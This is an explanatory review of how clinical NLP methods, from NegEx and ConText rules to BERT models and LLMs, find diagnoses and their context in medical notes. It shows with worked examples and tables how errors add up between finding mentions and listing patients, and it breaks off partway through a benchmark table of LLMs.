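NegEx wrongly negated 83 fewer conditions but missed 19 more negations. Chapman and colleagues attribute the gain in precision mainly to the shorter scope. The physicians had called some of the 49 wrongly negated conditions ambiguous, so not every error deleted a definite diagnosis.

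NegEx's published sensitivity and specificity are easy to confuse because a "positive" is a negated condition. The sensitivity of 77.8% is the share of absent conditions that NegEx marked as negated, and the specificity of 94.5% is the share of all other conditions that it did not mark as negated. *Automation of a problem list using natural language processing* (2005) swaps the two figures.

Of the 49 errors, 16 occurred because the developers had listed "versus" as a negation trigger. A doctor who writes "pneumonia versus bronchitis" is considering both diagnoses and has ruled out neither. The word "not" correctly signalled negation in only 14 of 24 cases. A rule that counts words can't distinguish "This is not an infection" from "This is not the source of the infection", which implies that there is an infection.

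### One sentence worked by hand

Take the invented sentence "Denies chest pain but has atrial fibrillation", about a patient with an irregular heartbeat and no pain. A version of NegEx with terminating words handles it as follows:

1. The dictionary step has marked "chest pain" and "atrial fibrillation".
2. NegEx finds the trigger "denies" and checks that it isn't part of a phrase to ignore.
3. It reads forward from "denies" and stops at "but".
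4. "Chest pain" is within the scope, so NegEx marks it as absent. "Atrial fibrillation" is outside, so it stays present.

The 2001 version had no terminating words, so step 3 would not stop at "but". A marked condition counts as one word, so three words ("chest pain", "but" and "has") separate "denies" from "atrial fibrillation", which is within the limit of five. The program would mark both conditions as absent and lose a true diagnosis. If no other note mentioned the atrial fibrillation, the patient would be missing from the list.

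Terminating words help only when the doctor uses them. If the doctor writes "and has" instead of "but has", the same error occurs. The developer can't simply add "and" to the list, because it also joins things that are absent, as in "no cough and fever". Chapman and colleagues found a real example in "no cyanosis and positive edema", where NegEx negated the edema (swelling) along with the cyanosis (bluish skin).

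The opposite error occurs in another invented sentence, "No fever, cough, wheeze, rash, vomiting, diarrhoea or pneumonia". Seven words separate "no" from "pneumonia", so a rule with a five-word scope treats pneumonia as present and wrongly counts the patient as a case. A negation phrase missing from the trigger list can cause the same error. For example, NegEx missed the negation in a report that a chest X-ray was "unremarkable for pneumonia".

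Some phrases don't fit a choice between present and absent. "No further seizures" means that the patient had seizures but they have stopped. The developers had set NegEx to ignore "no further", but the physicians usually read it as a negation.

### ConText: when, and whose

ConText also uses this method to determine when a condition occurred and whether the patient was the one who had it. By default, it labels each marked condition "affirmed", "recent" and "patient", but a trigger can change any of these values. In "Patient should return if she develops fever", the word "return" marks the fever as hypothetical. In a sentence about a father's heart failure, "father" assigns the condition to someone else. The 2007 version defined a condition as historical if it had begun at least 14 days before the emergency visit, a limit that users can change.

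By default, a trigger's scope runs to the end of the sentence instead of stopping after five words. The words that end a scope early differ between the three properties. In "History of COPD, presenting with shortness of breath", the word "presenting" ends the scope of "history", so the lung disease is historical and the breathlessness is recent. When a trigger comes after the condition, its scope runs back to the start of the sentence. *ContextD*, which concerns Dutch records, gives the example "viral infection is ruled out", where the trigger is "ruled out".

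| Label in the 90 reports | Found by ConText | Sensitivity | Wrongly assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negated | 750 of 773 | 97.0% | 23 |
| Historical | 66 of 98 | 67.4% | 23 |
| Hypothetical | 33 of 40 | 82.5% | 2 |
| Someone else's | 4 of 8 | 50.0% | 0 |

ConText's result for negation is much better than NegEx's in 2001, but its task was easier. It dealt with only 55 conditions, and an earlier step had already resolved some negations, such as "afebrile" for "no fever". The physician who set the reference standard also revised his labels after comparing them with the software's output, which may have favoured the software.

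Timing was harder because "history" can refer to years or to a few days, and because doctors express time in many ways. ConText's rule for "last x weeks" required a digit, so it missed "the last couple of weeks". Other errors came from the words that end a trigger's scope. One patient was told to return if she had chest discomfort "which was discussed with her, shortness of breath" or swelling. The word "her" ended the scope of "return", so ConText recorded the shortness of breath as a current symptom. Eight mentions of other people's conditions are too few to judge that part of the program, but two of the four misses occurred because "family history" wasn't on the list of triggers.

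ConText is still widely used, according to *A Case Demonstration of the Open Health Natural Language Processing Toolkit* (2024), which found no clear evidence that statistical methods do better. LLMs don't need trigger lists, but they also make context errors.

### The NegEx test set and other notes

The Freetext Matching Algorithm, the British program from the previous section, has its own negation rule, in which "no" applies to a whole list and stops at "but" or at the end of the sentence. Shah and colleagues compared this rule with the version of NegEx used by MetaMap on the NegEx test set, a public set of 2,376 sentences. Both programs found a term and gave it a negation status in 1,035 sentences. Both were right in 979 and both were wrong in 12. Only MetaMap was right in 28, and only the British program was right in 16.

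MetaMap was right in 97.3% of the sentences and the Freetext Matching Algorithm in 96.1%, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.096). The comparison leaves out more than half of the test set, including every sentence in which either program failed to find a term. High accuracy is also easy to reach, because a program that never negated anything would be right about 79% of the time on the full set. On the sample of general GP texts, 57 of the 75 terms (76%) that the Freetext Matching Algorithm reported as negated were correct.

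The test set also favours NegEx, since its sentences come from the University of Pittsburgh's hospitals, where NegEx was developed. Wu, Miller and colleagues (2014), in *Negation's Not Solved*, ran the unmodified NegEx rules on this set and on three other collections of medical text. The F-score for negated mentions was 95.3% on the NegEx test set and 82.1%, 71.3% and 62.3% on the others. Models trained on text from those three collections scored 93.6%, 73.6% and 93.5%.

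The lowest score for the rules comes from a test with only 48 negated mentions, so it is imprecise. Differences in labelling may also explain part of the drop. One collection treats "afebrile" as a negated condition, and the others don't because the word contains no separate negation. Even so, a team that installs NegEx can't assume that its published accuracy will hold for local notes.

### VTExt and the effect of repeated tuning

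Teams usually adapt context rules by running them on local notes and correcting the errors. *An Extraction Tool for Venous Thromboembolism Symptom Identification in Primary Care Notes* (Novoa-Laurentiev, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) describes 26 rounds of this process for VTExt, a rule-based program that finds symptoms of blood clots in the veins and lungs. The team built VTExt at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, for a national quality measure of how often doctors diagnose such clots late. In each round, they ran the program on 10 to 15 new notes, a trained reader judged its output sentence by sentence, and the developers changed the rules to prevent the errors. The rounds covered 17,585 sentences from 279 notes in total.

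In the first round, half of the sentences that VTExt flagged were false positives. It recorded shortness of breath as present in a patient who "deneis" it, because it didn't recognise the misspelt trigger. It also extracted chest pain from a prescription for tablets to take "as needed" for chest pain, and low oxygen from a note of its "resolution". In long sentences, VTExt linked symptoms to negations that were too far away. After trying several limits, the developers set a maximum distance of 150 characters.

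| Test, counted by sentence | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with clots, round 1 | 86.3% | 50.0% |
| Patients with clots, round 9 | 96.6% | 85.1% |
| Patients with clots, round 17 | 100% | 75.0% |
| Patients with clots, round 26 | 100% | 100% |
| Patients without clots, last of 5 rounds | 89.5% | 85.0% |
| University of Kentucky | 66% | 100% |
| Penn State Health | 61% | 98% |

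Each round used new notes, so the perfect score in round 26 did not come from testing the program on notes it had already been tuned to. The score is still flattering, because the team had decided to continue until precision reached at least 95%, and a process that stops at the first good result is likely to stop on an easy batch. Some batches also had very few sentences that contained a symptom. The figures for round 17 are consistent with only three such sentences, plus one false positive. Novoa-Laurentiev and colleagues also acknowledge that VTExt still can't handle misspellings, so it would not keep a perfect score for long.

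A fairer final test would use a larger set of notes that the team had set aside at the start and ran the program on only once. The tests at two outside hospital systems, with 500 labelled sentences each, came closest to this. VTExt raised almost no false alarms there but missed more than a third of the sentences with symptoms. It missed some because of vocabulary, such as "black and blue area" for a bruise, and others because of double negation. In "SOB not resolved", the patient is still short of breath, but VTExt treated "resolved" as a negation and ignored the "not". Tuning had adapted the program to how doctors in one hospital group write.

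### Headings, templates and copied text

The words that show whether the patient has a condition are often outside the sentence that names it. "Breast cancer" on a line of its own refers to the patient under "Past medical history" but to a relative under "Family history". ConText can apply a heading to the whole section below it if the program recognises the heading.

Identifying section headings takes a lot of work. *Development and evaluation of an interoperable natural language processing system* (Chapman, Peterson and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that finds pneumonia in the records of the US veterans' health service. Of its 782 rules, 288 identify section headings and 178 handle negation and other context. One heading for a problem list was "Computerized Problem List is the source for the following:". A systematic review, *Current approaches to identify sections within clinical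 narratives from electronic health records*, found that matching the exact text of headings improves precision but misses sections where headings aren't standardised.

Models that learn to recognise headings make similar mistakes. The one in *Recognition and Evaluation of Clinical Section Headings in Clinical Documents* missed abbreviations such as "ROS" for "review of systems". It also mistook "medical history" for a heading in a sentence about a woman who had had throat cancer. One missed heading may change the meaning of every diagnosis below it. Simple shortcuts are also risky. Mahmoudi, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Caregiver Availability Using Medical Notes With Rule-Based Natural Language Processing*, deleted "family history" and the rest of the line so that their program would not mistake the relatives listed there for carers. In a search for diagnoses, that rule would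 leave in any relatives' diagnoses that continued onto the next line.

Forms with tick boxes don't contain sentences. *Developing a manually annotated clinical document corpus to identify phenotypic information* (South, Shen and colleagues, 2009) gives an example from the veterans' health service in which "[X] Diarrhea" means that the patient has diarrhoea. An empty box differs only in lacking the X. The original NegEx removed all punctuation before it looked for triggers, so an empty box would leave just the word "diarrhea", which counts as present by default. A program without a rule for boxes could therefore record every symptom on the form as present. Unfinished templates are ambiguous even to people. One note had the prompt "colon screening" with nothing after it, which could mean that the patient had no screening or that nobody filled in the line.

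Clinicians also paste text from one document into another. In an emergency note, the heading "Impression" may introduce the emergency doctor's own conclusion or a pasted radiologist's report, and the pneumonia program needed a special rule to tell them apart. MiADE, the London program that suggests entries to clinicians, avoids some problems of context by ignoring prose.

Human readers don't always agree on context either. South and colleagues had two clinicians annotate 316 notes and measured their agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.67 both for negation and for whether a condition was recent or historical. In the NegEx study, pairs of physicians read 200 of the sentences and disagreed about only one term. The physicians judged marked terms in single sentences, whereas the two clinicians had to find the relevant terms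 themselves in whole notes full of templates.

### Filters for suspected and past disease

Once a program has labelled each mention, its users must decide which labels count towards a diagnosis. Suppose that 100 patients have pneumonia. Clinicians state the diagnosis outright in the notes of 80 and write only "possible pneumonia" in the notes of the other 20. Another 30 patients have "possible pneumonia" in their notes but turn out to have something else. If the program filters out mentions of suspected disease, it finds 80 of the 100 cases with no false positives. Without the filter, it finds all 100 but adds 30 false positives, and its positive predictive value is 77%.

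Shah and colleagues counted only definite diagnoses. Chapman and colleagues also counted possible diagnoses of pneumonia, but the same words could mean different things in different documents. A doctor who writes "rule out pneumonia" in the assessment section of an emergency note considers pneumonia likely enough to investigate, so their program counts it as possible. In a radiology report, the phrase only gives the reason for the scan, so the program ignores it.

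The team also set the balance separately for each type of document. It favoured sensitivity in radiology reports, because their main purpose was to confirm pneumonia that a clinician had already diagnosed. On 100 test reports, sensitivity was 96.2% and positive predictive value 71.4%. For discharge summaries, the figures were 93.0% and 88.3%. When the team moved the program to the University of Utah, the positive predictive value for discharge summaries fell to 65.5%. Adding 34 rules for local headings and wording raised it to 75.0%.

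Whether to filter out past disease depends on the condition and the study question. COPD is chronic, so a patient with a "history of COPD" still has it, and a filter that drops historical mentions would remove a true case. "Had an MI in 1996" is a false positive in a study of new heart attacks but a true positive in a study of everyone who has ever had one.

Whether a wrong diagnosis counts as a case can depend on the case definition. Chapman and colleagues show a discharge summary in which pneumonia is the admission diagnosis and heart failure the final one. A register of pneumonia patients should exclude this person, but a study of how often emergency doctors misdiagnose pneumonia, which was one of the purposes of the program, should include them. A program that deletes filtered mentions can serve only one of these uses. The Freetext Matching Algorithm instead outputs labels such as "negative"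 and "past medical history" alongside the diagnoses, so researchers can apply their own case definition afterwards.

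## From mentions to a list of patients: how losses add up

After a program has found the mentions in a patient's notes and checked their context, it still has to determine whether the patient goes on the list. It can miss cases at this point even if it has labelled every mention correctly.

### Rules for classifying a patient

The most inclusive rule lists a patient if any note contains a mention labelled as present. It misses the fewest cases, but a single error can add a patient who doesn't have the condition. Requiring mentions in two different notes removes many of these false cases. With the program that wrongly flags one note in 200, the chance of listing a patient who has 100 notes but not the condition falls from 39% to 9%.

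The two-note rule loses every patient whose condition appears in only one note. It also removes few of the errors that recur across notes. A program that mistakes "st depression" for a depressive disorder will do so in every heart tracing report that contains the phrase, and clinicians may paste a wrong diagnosis from one note into the next.

Mentions can also contradict each other. In a 2008 competition on obesity records, the winning system let a positive mention override any negative ones, and a negative mention override uncertain ones (Yao, Mao and Luo, 2019, *Clinical text classification with rule-based features and knowledge-guided convolutional neural networks*). *The Mayo/MITRE System for Discovery of Obesity and Its Comorbidities* (Savova, Clark and colleagues) describes a competing system that took a vote among mentions, weighted partly by the section of the document they appeared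 in. If a summary had one positive mention and three negative ones, the winning system would mark the condition as present, while the vote would probably mark it as absent. Giving positive mentions priority protects sensitivity, but a single negative mention misread as positive then creates a false case.

Many teams combine the text with codes, prescriptions or test results. The table shows the effect for 1,000 invented patients, of whom 100 have the condition. The text search finds 80 of the 100 and wrongly flags 4% of the 900 without it. The structured data identify 70 of the 100 and wrongly flag 2% of the 900. The example assumes that errors in the two sources are independent.

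| Rule | True cases found | False positives | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 80 | 36 | 80% | 69% |
| Structured data alone | 70 | 18 | 70% | 80% |
| Either source | 94 | 53 | 94% | 64% |
| Both sources | 56 | 1 | 56% | 98% |

Requiring both sources would be less precise in practice, because a doctor who writes down a wrong diagnosis may also code it and prescribe a drug for it.

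In *Combining billing codes, clinical notes, and medications from electronic health records*, Wei, Teixeira and colleagues (2016) measured the trade-off between positive predictive value and sensitivity for ten diseases. Billing codes alone had an average positive predictive value of 0.71. Requiring evidence from at least two of the three sources raised it to 0.91, but the average F-score rose only from 0.67 to 0.70. These averages imply that sensitivity fell from roughly 63% to 57%, although it can't be calculated exactly from averages over ten diseases.

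The choice of rule can more than double the apparent prevalence of a disease. *The CARPEDIEM Algorithm* reports a heart failure prevalence of 6.1% under a preliminary rule that counted anyone with any one of several signs, such as a hospital stay or drug treatment. The final, stricter rules gave 2.3%, and family doctors' assessments gave 1.3%. The researchers suspected that the first figure included many false positives. The doctors may have missed cases, so the true prevalence could be above 1.3%.

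A team can use the number of positive mentions per patient as an input to a model that learns to classify patients from examples, instead of choosing a fixed threshold. *SemEHR* reports that this input was useful.

### How losses multiply

A patient with a single mention reaches the list only if the program succeeds at every step, so

overall sensitivity = S₁ × S₂ × S₃.

Here S₁ is the share of true cases whose mention the program finds, S₂ is the share of these found cases whose context it labels correctly, and S₃ is the share of the remaining cases that the patient-level rule accepts. If the three values are 90%, 95% and 90%, 90 of 100 true cases remain after the first step, 85.5 after the second and about 77 after the third. The program loses almost a quarter of the cases, although no single step loses more than a tenth. If the program receives the relevant document for only 80% of cases,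 overall sensitivity drops to 62%.

*Enhancing Comparative Effectiveness Research With Automated Pediatric Pneumonia Detection* gives counts that fit this formula. Children's radiology reports contained 312 mentions of infiltrates, which are abnormal patches in the lung. The program found 289 of them (92.6%) and correctly labelled the context of 272 of those (94.1%). Multiplying the two percentages gives 87.2%, which is 272 out of 312.

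### When repeated mentions help

If a patient has several mentions, the program has several chances. Under the any-mention rule, a program that finds each mention with probability s, independently of the others, finds a patient with k mentions with probability

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

The table uses s = 60%. The last column assumes that the notes of 30% of patients always use a wording that the program's rules don't cover. For the other patients, the program finds six mentions in seven, so it still finds 60% of all mentions.

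| Notes that mention the condition | Any mention, independent misses | Two mentions, independent misses | Any mention, same wording throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| 2 | 84% | 36% | 69% |
| 3 | 94% | 65% | 70% |
| 5 | 99% | 91% | 70% |

If the program misses each mention independently, five mentions are enough to find almost every patient. If a patient's doctors always use the same wording, sensitivity never rises above 70%, however many notes the patient has. Real records can be close to the second case, as with the Michigan kidney patients whose notes mostly kept to one form, either "stage 3" or "stage III". Copied text has the same effect, because a program that doesn't recognise a phrase misses every copy of it.

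### Where the causes of death were lost

The Freetext Matching Algorithm, the dictionary program for British GP records, found 92.9% of the diagnoses in texts about deaths. Shah and colleagues combined it with selection rules to find the underlying cause of death for 3,310 patients who died in 2001. They found a cause for 2,116 of these patients by reading the records, and the automatic method gave the right cause for 1,156 of those 2,116 (54.6%).

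This was harder than finding diagnoses, because the program had to choose one cause per patient. A British death certificate lists the conditions that led to death on lines Ia, Ib and Ic, and the underlying cause is usually on the lowest line used. If the lines read "aspiration pneumonia", "stroke" and "atrial fibrillation", the underlying cause is atrial fibrillation.

The program gave priority to certificate entries, then to text that explicitly stated a cause of death, then to codes dated on or after the day of death, and last to other text attached to a code for death. If this produced a single diagnosis, the program accepted it. If it produced several with certificate lines, the program chose the diagnosis on the lowest line. It left all other cases for a person to review.

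| | Patients |
|---|---|
| Died in 2001 | 3,310 |
| No cause found anywhere in the record | −1,194 |
| Cause only in codes dated before death | −207 |
| Cause in free text but missed by the text matcher | about −45 |
| No single cause chosen | about −580 |
| Wrong cause chosen | −124 |
| Right cause chosen | 1,156 |

Two of these rows are estimates. For 642 patients the cause was only in free text, and a program that misses 7.1% of diagnoses would miss about 45 of them. The 580 is the number left after subtracting the other losses, assuming that all 124 patients with a wrong cause had a correct one on record. The most likely explanation for most of the 580 is that the record listed several diagnoses with none marked as the underlying cause.

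A better dictionary would therefore have recovered very few patients. Consulting codes recorded before death could have recovered up to 207, but the reviewers accepted such codes only when the sequence of events made the cause obvious, as when palliative care followed a cancer diagnosis. This judgment is difficult to encode as a rule.

Some losses matter less than others. A person can still settle the cases left for review, and 56 of the 124 wrong causes were in the right chapter of ICD-10, for example "ischaemic heart disease" instead of "myocardial infarction". But the 54.6% leaves out everyone with no recorded cause. The program was right for 34.9% of all 3,310 deaths.

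### MiADE's component scores

Multiplying published scores gives the right answer only if each score covers all the cases that remained after the previous step. Jiang-Kells and colleagues tested MiADE, the London program that suggests diagnoses to clinicians, on 50 discharge summaries. Two annotators labelled each summary independently, and a third resolved their disagreements.

| Test (diagnoses only) | Correct | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
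|---|---|---|---|
| Finding diagnoses | 144 of 169 | 85.2% | 83.2% |
| Context, matched items only | 96 of 96 | 100% | 80.7% |
| Full pipeline | 79 of 105 | 75.2% | 64.8% |

Multiplying the first two sensitivities gives 85.2%, ten percentage points more than the full pipeline achieved.

The context test covered only diagnoses that MiADE had found and that the researchers could match to the annotators' labels. Matching was difficult because MiADE's text cleaning had shifted the positions of words. The test included only 261 of the 551 symptoms and diagnoses in the summaries. A diagnosis that MiADE had missed could not count as a context error, and those included may have been more clearly written than average.

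The perfect score is also weak evidence that MiADE handled context well, because a filter that accepts almost everything will rarely reject a true case. The test included 25 diagnoses that MiADE should have withheld, for example because the patient didn't have them, and it accepted 23 of them.

The tests also counted different things. The 169 diagnoses include any that the annotators marked as negated or merely suspected, while the 105 are only those that MiADE should have suggested. If MiADE was worse at finding the 105 than the rest, the final score would be lower even with flawless context detection. The context test matched individual mentions, whereas the other two compared lists of concepts for each document. This may be why the context test has more successes (96) than the full pipeline (79).

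With only 105 diagnoses, the 95% confidence interval for the full pipeline is wide, from 66.2% to 82.5%. The researchers also switched off section-heading detection to see how well MiADE worked on prose. The hospital's live version ignores prose, so its accuracy could be quite different. To know how many cases its list will miss, a team has to test the whole process, with the settings it will use, against a list of patients compiled by hand.

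### Few notes and missing documents

The number of notes varies widely between patients. *Mapping each pre-existing condition's association to short-term and long-term COVID-19 complications* used Mayo Clinic records with an average of 567 notes per patient, but someone who has just joined a practice or rarely sees a doctor may have two or three. In the invented example above, the any-mention rule finds 99% of patients with five mentions but only 60% of those with one, whom the two-mention rule always misses. This difference can bias research if people with few notes also differ in other ways, and a single overall sensitivity figure does not show it.

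Some documents never reach the program. The diagnosis may be in another hospital's records or in a letter scanned as an image, or researchers may exclude whole types of document, as the Mayo Clinic study did with radiology and pathology reports. If the annotators read only the documents that the program received, its measured sensitivity doesn't include these losses.

Linking GP records to another source can fill some of the gaps. From 2001, the national death register supplied causes of death for about half of the English patients in the database that Shah and colleagues used. For earlier deaths, and for patients at practices without this link, researchers had only the GP record.

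### Conditions that are implied but never named

A discharge summary may give a patient's height and weight without mentioning obesity, or list insulin without mentioning diabetes. i2b2, a US research programme that shared medical records for software tests, ran the 2008 obesity competition to test whether software could detect such cases. According to *2008 Challenge*, the data consisted of 1,237 discharge summaries of patients who were overweight or diabetic.

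Two obesity specialists assessed each patient for obesity and 15 related conditions. They made a "textual" judgment based on what the summary stated and an "intuitive" one based on what it implied. i2b2's *FAQ* (2008) explains that a judgment was intuitive if it required any thinking, such as calculating a body mass index.

The specialists agreed less often about implied conditions. For venous insufficiency, a circulation problem in the legs, kappa was 0.79 for textual judgments and 0.44 for intuitive ones. For acid reflux it fell from 0.89 to 0.59, but for gout it hardly changed. A third doctor settled disagreements about textual judgments, but i2b2 removed disputed intuitive judgments from the data, so the remaining intuitive cases were probably easier than those in ordinary records.

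Yao and colleagues report that, in the test data, the specialists judged a condition present 2,192 times from explicit statements and 2,285 times when they could also draw inferences. The difference is only 4%, but it would probably have been larger if i2b2 had kept the disputed cases.

*Recognizing obesity and comorbidities in sparse data* (2009) reports the results of a challenge with thirty teams. The best systems for stated conditions filtered out misleading parts of the summary, then used dictionaries, negation detection and rules. For implied conditions, adding symptoms, medications and general medical knowledge helped.

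Savova and colleagues' system detected about 94% of the conditions that were present according to the textual judgments, and 86% according to the intuitive ones. Some of this gap may be due to a processing error that left one set of inputs out of their system for intuitive judgments. They observed that the presence of an HbA1c test, which measures long-term blood sugar, seemed to be as good an indicator of diabetes as its result. The only drugs the system used as clues were those that lower cholesterol, and they expected to find more cases by adding others, such as drugs for acid reflux.

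Other researchers inferred diagnoses from structured data without reading the notes. In 2011, Adam Wright's team in Boston published rules for 17 conditions, based on medications, test results, vital signs and billing codes. A patient who takes metformin and has had several abnormal HbA1c results, for example, probably has diabetes. *Improving completeness of electronic problem lists through clinical decision support* (Wright, Pang and colleagues, 2012) reports that the rules averaged 83.9% sensitivity and 91.7% positive predictive value on validation records.

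The developers had favoured precision because the rules triggered alerts, and false alerts might annoy doctors. *A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention* describes the same priority in a later set of rules for 12 conditions. Looser rules might be better for a research list that someone will check by hand.

Structured data also couldn't always identify the exact disease. Asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease have similar treatments, so Wright and colleagues used one rule for both. Such rules depend on doctors having tested or treated the patient. Someone who controls diabetes by diet alone has no metformin prescription, so a sentence in a note may be the only record of the disease.

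## Machine learning and large language models in place of rules

A rule-based system finds only the wordings that its developers thought of. A machine learning model learns from examples which words go with a condition, so it can recognise combinations that nobody wrote down. LLMs often need only instructions and no labelled examples. Both approaches recover some of the cases that rules miss, but they also make new kinds of error, and rules still do better on some tasks.

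### Models trained on labelled notes

A trained classifier assigns a label such as "heart failure: yes" to a whole note or patient. A trained concept recogniser, such as the model that found diagnoses in the Australian eye clinic's notes, marks the words that name a condition. Both learn from labelled notes, so developers spend their time labelling instead of writing rules. Notes on a rare condition may be too few to learn from.

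Many of these models are versions of BERT, a 2018 Google language model that learned general language patterns from unlabelled text. *Automated extraction of fluoropyrimidine treatment and treatment-related toxicities from clinical notes* compares several methods for finding the side effects of a group of cancer drugs. ClinicalBERT, a version adapted to medical text, reached F-scores of 0.854 for heart failure and 0.901 for irregular heartbeat. Llama 3.1 8B, a small LLM from Meta that was given only instructions, scored 0.727 and 0.970 respectively. According to *ICD coding of death certificates with generative language models*, earlier work found that LLMs hardly outperformed BERT-type models at classification, and they usually need modification to assign ICD codes well.

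### How an LLM extracts a diagnosis

An LLM works from a prompt, which is a text containing the instructions and the note. Yoshihara, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information*, published the prompt they used to extract symptoms and vaccinations from Japanese primary care notes. It has five parts:

1. The task, which is to extract items from a medical record.
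2. The output format. The model must use JSON, a standard format that pairs each item with a value, such as "fever": 1, so that an ordinary program can read the result.
3. A description of each item.
4. Some example notes with the correct output.
5. The note to process.

The prompt also instructs the model to skip any item it is unsure about. This single line probably reduces false positives but also lowers sensitivity, because the model misses more cases.

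An LLM can recognise wording that isn't in the prompt because its training text contained many ways of describing the same thing. *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model* (Hier, Srinivasula and Carrithers, 2026) gives the example of a patient who is "clumsy on finger-to-nose testing", a sign of poor coordination (ataxia). An LLM can also process the whole note at once, so a heading or a later sentence can influence the result. But users can't look up in advance which wordings an LLM will miss, as they can with a word list.

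### Where LLMs did better than rules

*Automating clinical phenotyping using natural language processing* (Schmidt, Ibing and colleagues, 2026) compared hand-written rules with GPT-4 on the records of patients with Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut, at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. One task was to find the patient's age at diagnosis. Some notes state the age, but most give only the year of diagnosis or how long the patient has had the disease. An answer counted as correct if it was within a year of the true age.

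On 80 notes, GPT-4 had a sensitivity of 1.00 and the rules had 0.78, both with a precision of 0.87. These figures count a wrong age as a false positive, never as a miss. The published percentages imply that GPT-4 gave the right age for about 61 of the 64 notes that contained the information, and the rules for about 45. They also imply that GPT-4 gave an age for about 6 of the 16 notes without the information, while the rules did so for only one.

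At patient level, GPT-4 had almost no advantage over the rules. It gave an age for all 458 patients, so its sensitivity was still 1.00, but only 59% of those ages were right. The rules had a sensitivity of 0.73 and a precision of 0.70, which means they gave the right age for about 56% of patients. The people who set the reference ages used the full chart, but neither method had access to endoscopy or pathology reports. Both methods also received only notes with phrases such as "diagnosed" or "age at", so the note-level scores don't cover the notes this filter discarded.

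The Japanese study shows more clearly which items are hard for rules. Yoshihara and colleagues used notes from five clinics. They had physicians write text patterns based on 622 notes, then tested the patterns on 151 others. They also gave 18 worked examples to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and trained Gemma 2 27B further on labelled notes (fine-tuning). Gemma 2 27B is an LLM from Google that can run on a clinic's own computers.

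| F-score | Rules | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Fine-tuned Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue, muscle or joint pain | 0.926 | 0.945 | 0.926 |
| Respiratory symptoms | 0.892 | 0.936 | 0.938 |
| Gastrointestinal symptoms | 0.746 | 0.894 | 0.955 |
| Vaccination | 0.437 | 0.755 | 0.836 |
| Date of onset | 0.168 | 0.895 | 0.957 |
| Average of nine categories | 0.685 | 0.875 | 0.906 |

The rules nearly matched the LLMs on fatigue and respiratory symptoms, because doctors described these in similar words. The rules failed on dates of onset, which a program often has to work out from the date of the visit and a phrase like "yesterday morning". The difference between Claude and the fine-tuned model could be due to chance. About 80% of the notes mentioned COVID-19, and on the 31 test notes that didn't, Claude's average F-score was only 0.735. Many of the LLMs' errors came from lists such as "Diarrhea,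 nausea negative", where even a doctor may be unsure whether "negative" applies to both symptoms.

In *Locally deployed large language model for real‐world lecanemab eligibility pre‐screening*, Miklitz, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could pick out patients who might qualify for lecanemab, a drug for early Alzheimer's disease. They used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that a hospital can run on its own computers. The LLM and a rule-based program each extracted diagnoses, drugs, test results and scan findings from German memory clinic reports. The same rules then classified patients as eligible, potentially eligible or not eligible, so any difference in the results came from the extraction.

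On 99 reports that the team had set aside, the LLM version classified 93 patients correctly (94%) and the rule-based version classified 79 correctly (80%). The LLM version found all 16 eligible patients, and the rule-based version found 10. Two clinicians working separately were right for 92% and 94%, although the reference standard was their own consensus. The rules had been right for 90% of the reports used to develop them, so their accuracy fell by ten percentage points on new reports, while the LLM version's fell by two. The rules made some errors because they did not cover every way of writing that a scan showed no bleeding or stroke. In other cases they treated a diagnosis under consideration as confirmed, or a laboratory's reference range as the patient's result.

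### Where rules did as well or better

Rules can outperform LLMs when people write in a regular way. *Privacy-preserving augmentation of structured telehealth activity data in diabetes patients* (Wiesmüller, Kreiner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on messages that Austrian patients had typed into a telehealth system. The task was to extract physical activity, not diagnoses. The team wrote 54 text patterns for types of activity and several more for durations, distances and other measurements. The LLM was Mistral 7B, a small model that they could run themselves.

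In a test on 1,000 messages, the patterns detected 92% of those that named a type of activity, with 99% precision. Mistral detected 76%, with 71% precision. It extracted "cycling" from a message that read only "3, 7km–50min", and it turned "6, 73 Km" in another into 673. The patterns did especially well on heart rates, which patients almost always wrote in the same form. They also needed less than 1% of Mistral's estimated computing time.

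For privacy reasons, Wiesmüller and colleagues tested a larger model, GPT-4.1, only on 100 artificial messages. Of the 24 that named an activity, the patterns found 22, Mistral 20 and GPT-4.1 18. Five of GPT-4.1's six misses were housework or gardening, which the examples in the prompt did not include. The team had tuned the prompts for Mistral, so this is weak evidence that rules would beat a large model with a prompt tuned for it. However, they cite two earlier studies, on neurofibromatosis and psychiatry notes, in which rules also beat LLMs.

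*Extracting Breast Cancer Phenotypes from Clinical Notes* (2026) reports mixed results for an older dictionary-based method and an LLM, Llama 3 8B. Five physicians labelled 150 cancer notes. For cancer stage, the dictionary method was right in 121 of the 123 notes with published results for it, and the LLM in 124 of 150. For biomarkers, which are tumour features that guide treatment, the dictionary method was right in 82 of 123 and the LLM in 133 of 150. Doctors probably describe stage in fewer ways than biomarkers, which may be why the dictionary method did better on stage. The 27 notes without results for the dictionary method may also have been harder than the rest, which would make the comparison unfair to the LLM.

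Rules did well on one task in the Crohn's disease study too. In 150 notes, they detected every narrowing or abnormal passage in the bowel, while GPT-4 detected 95%. But writing those rules took about two months of full-time work, compared with about a day for the prompt.

Rules suit measurements, cancer stages and other items that staff write in a few fixed ways, especially where a hospital can run only a small LLM. LLMs are a better choice when a program has to work out a date, interpret unfamiliar negations or combine clues from different parts of a note.

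### A benchmark of 46 LLMs

None of these comparisons covers a wide range of diagnoses. In *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026) tested 46 LLMs on 380 notes from two US institutions. They asked each model 29 separate questions about every note, one for each condition on a standard list. According to the human labels, the right answer was "yes" for 1,666 of these 11,020 questions. The table shows six of the models.

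| Model | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 66.2% | 78.5% | 71.8% |
| GPT-4o | 64.4% | 78.5% | 70.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.6% | 69.7% | 72.5% |
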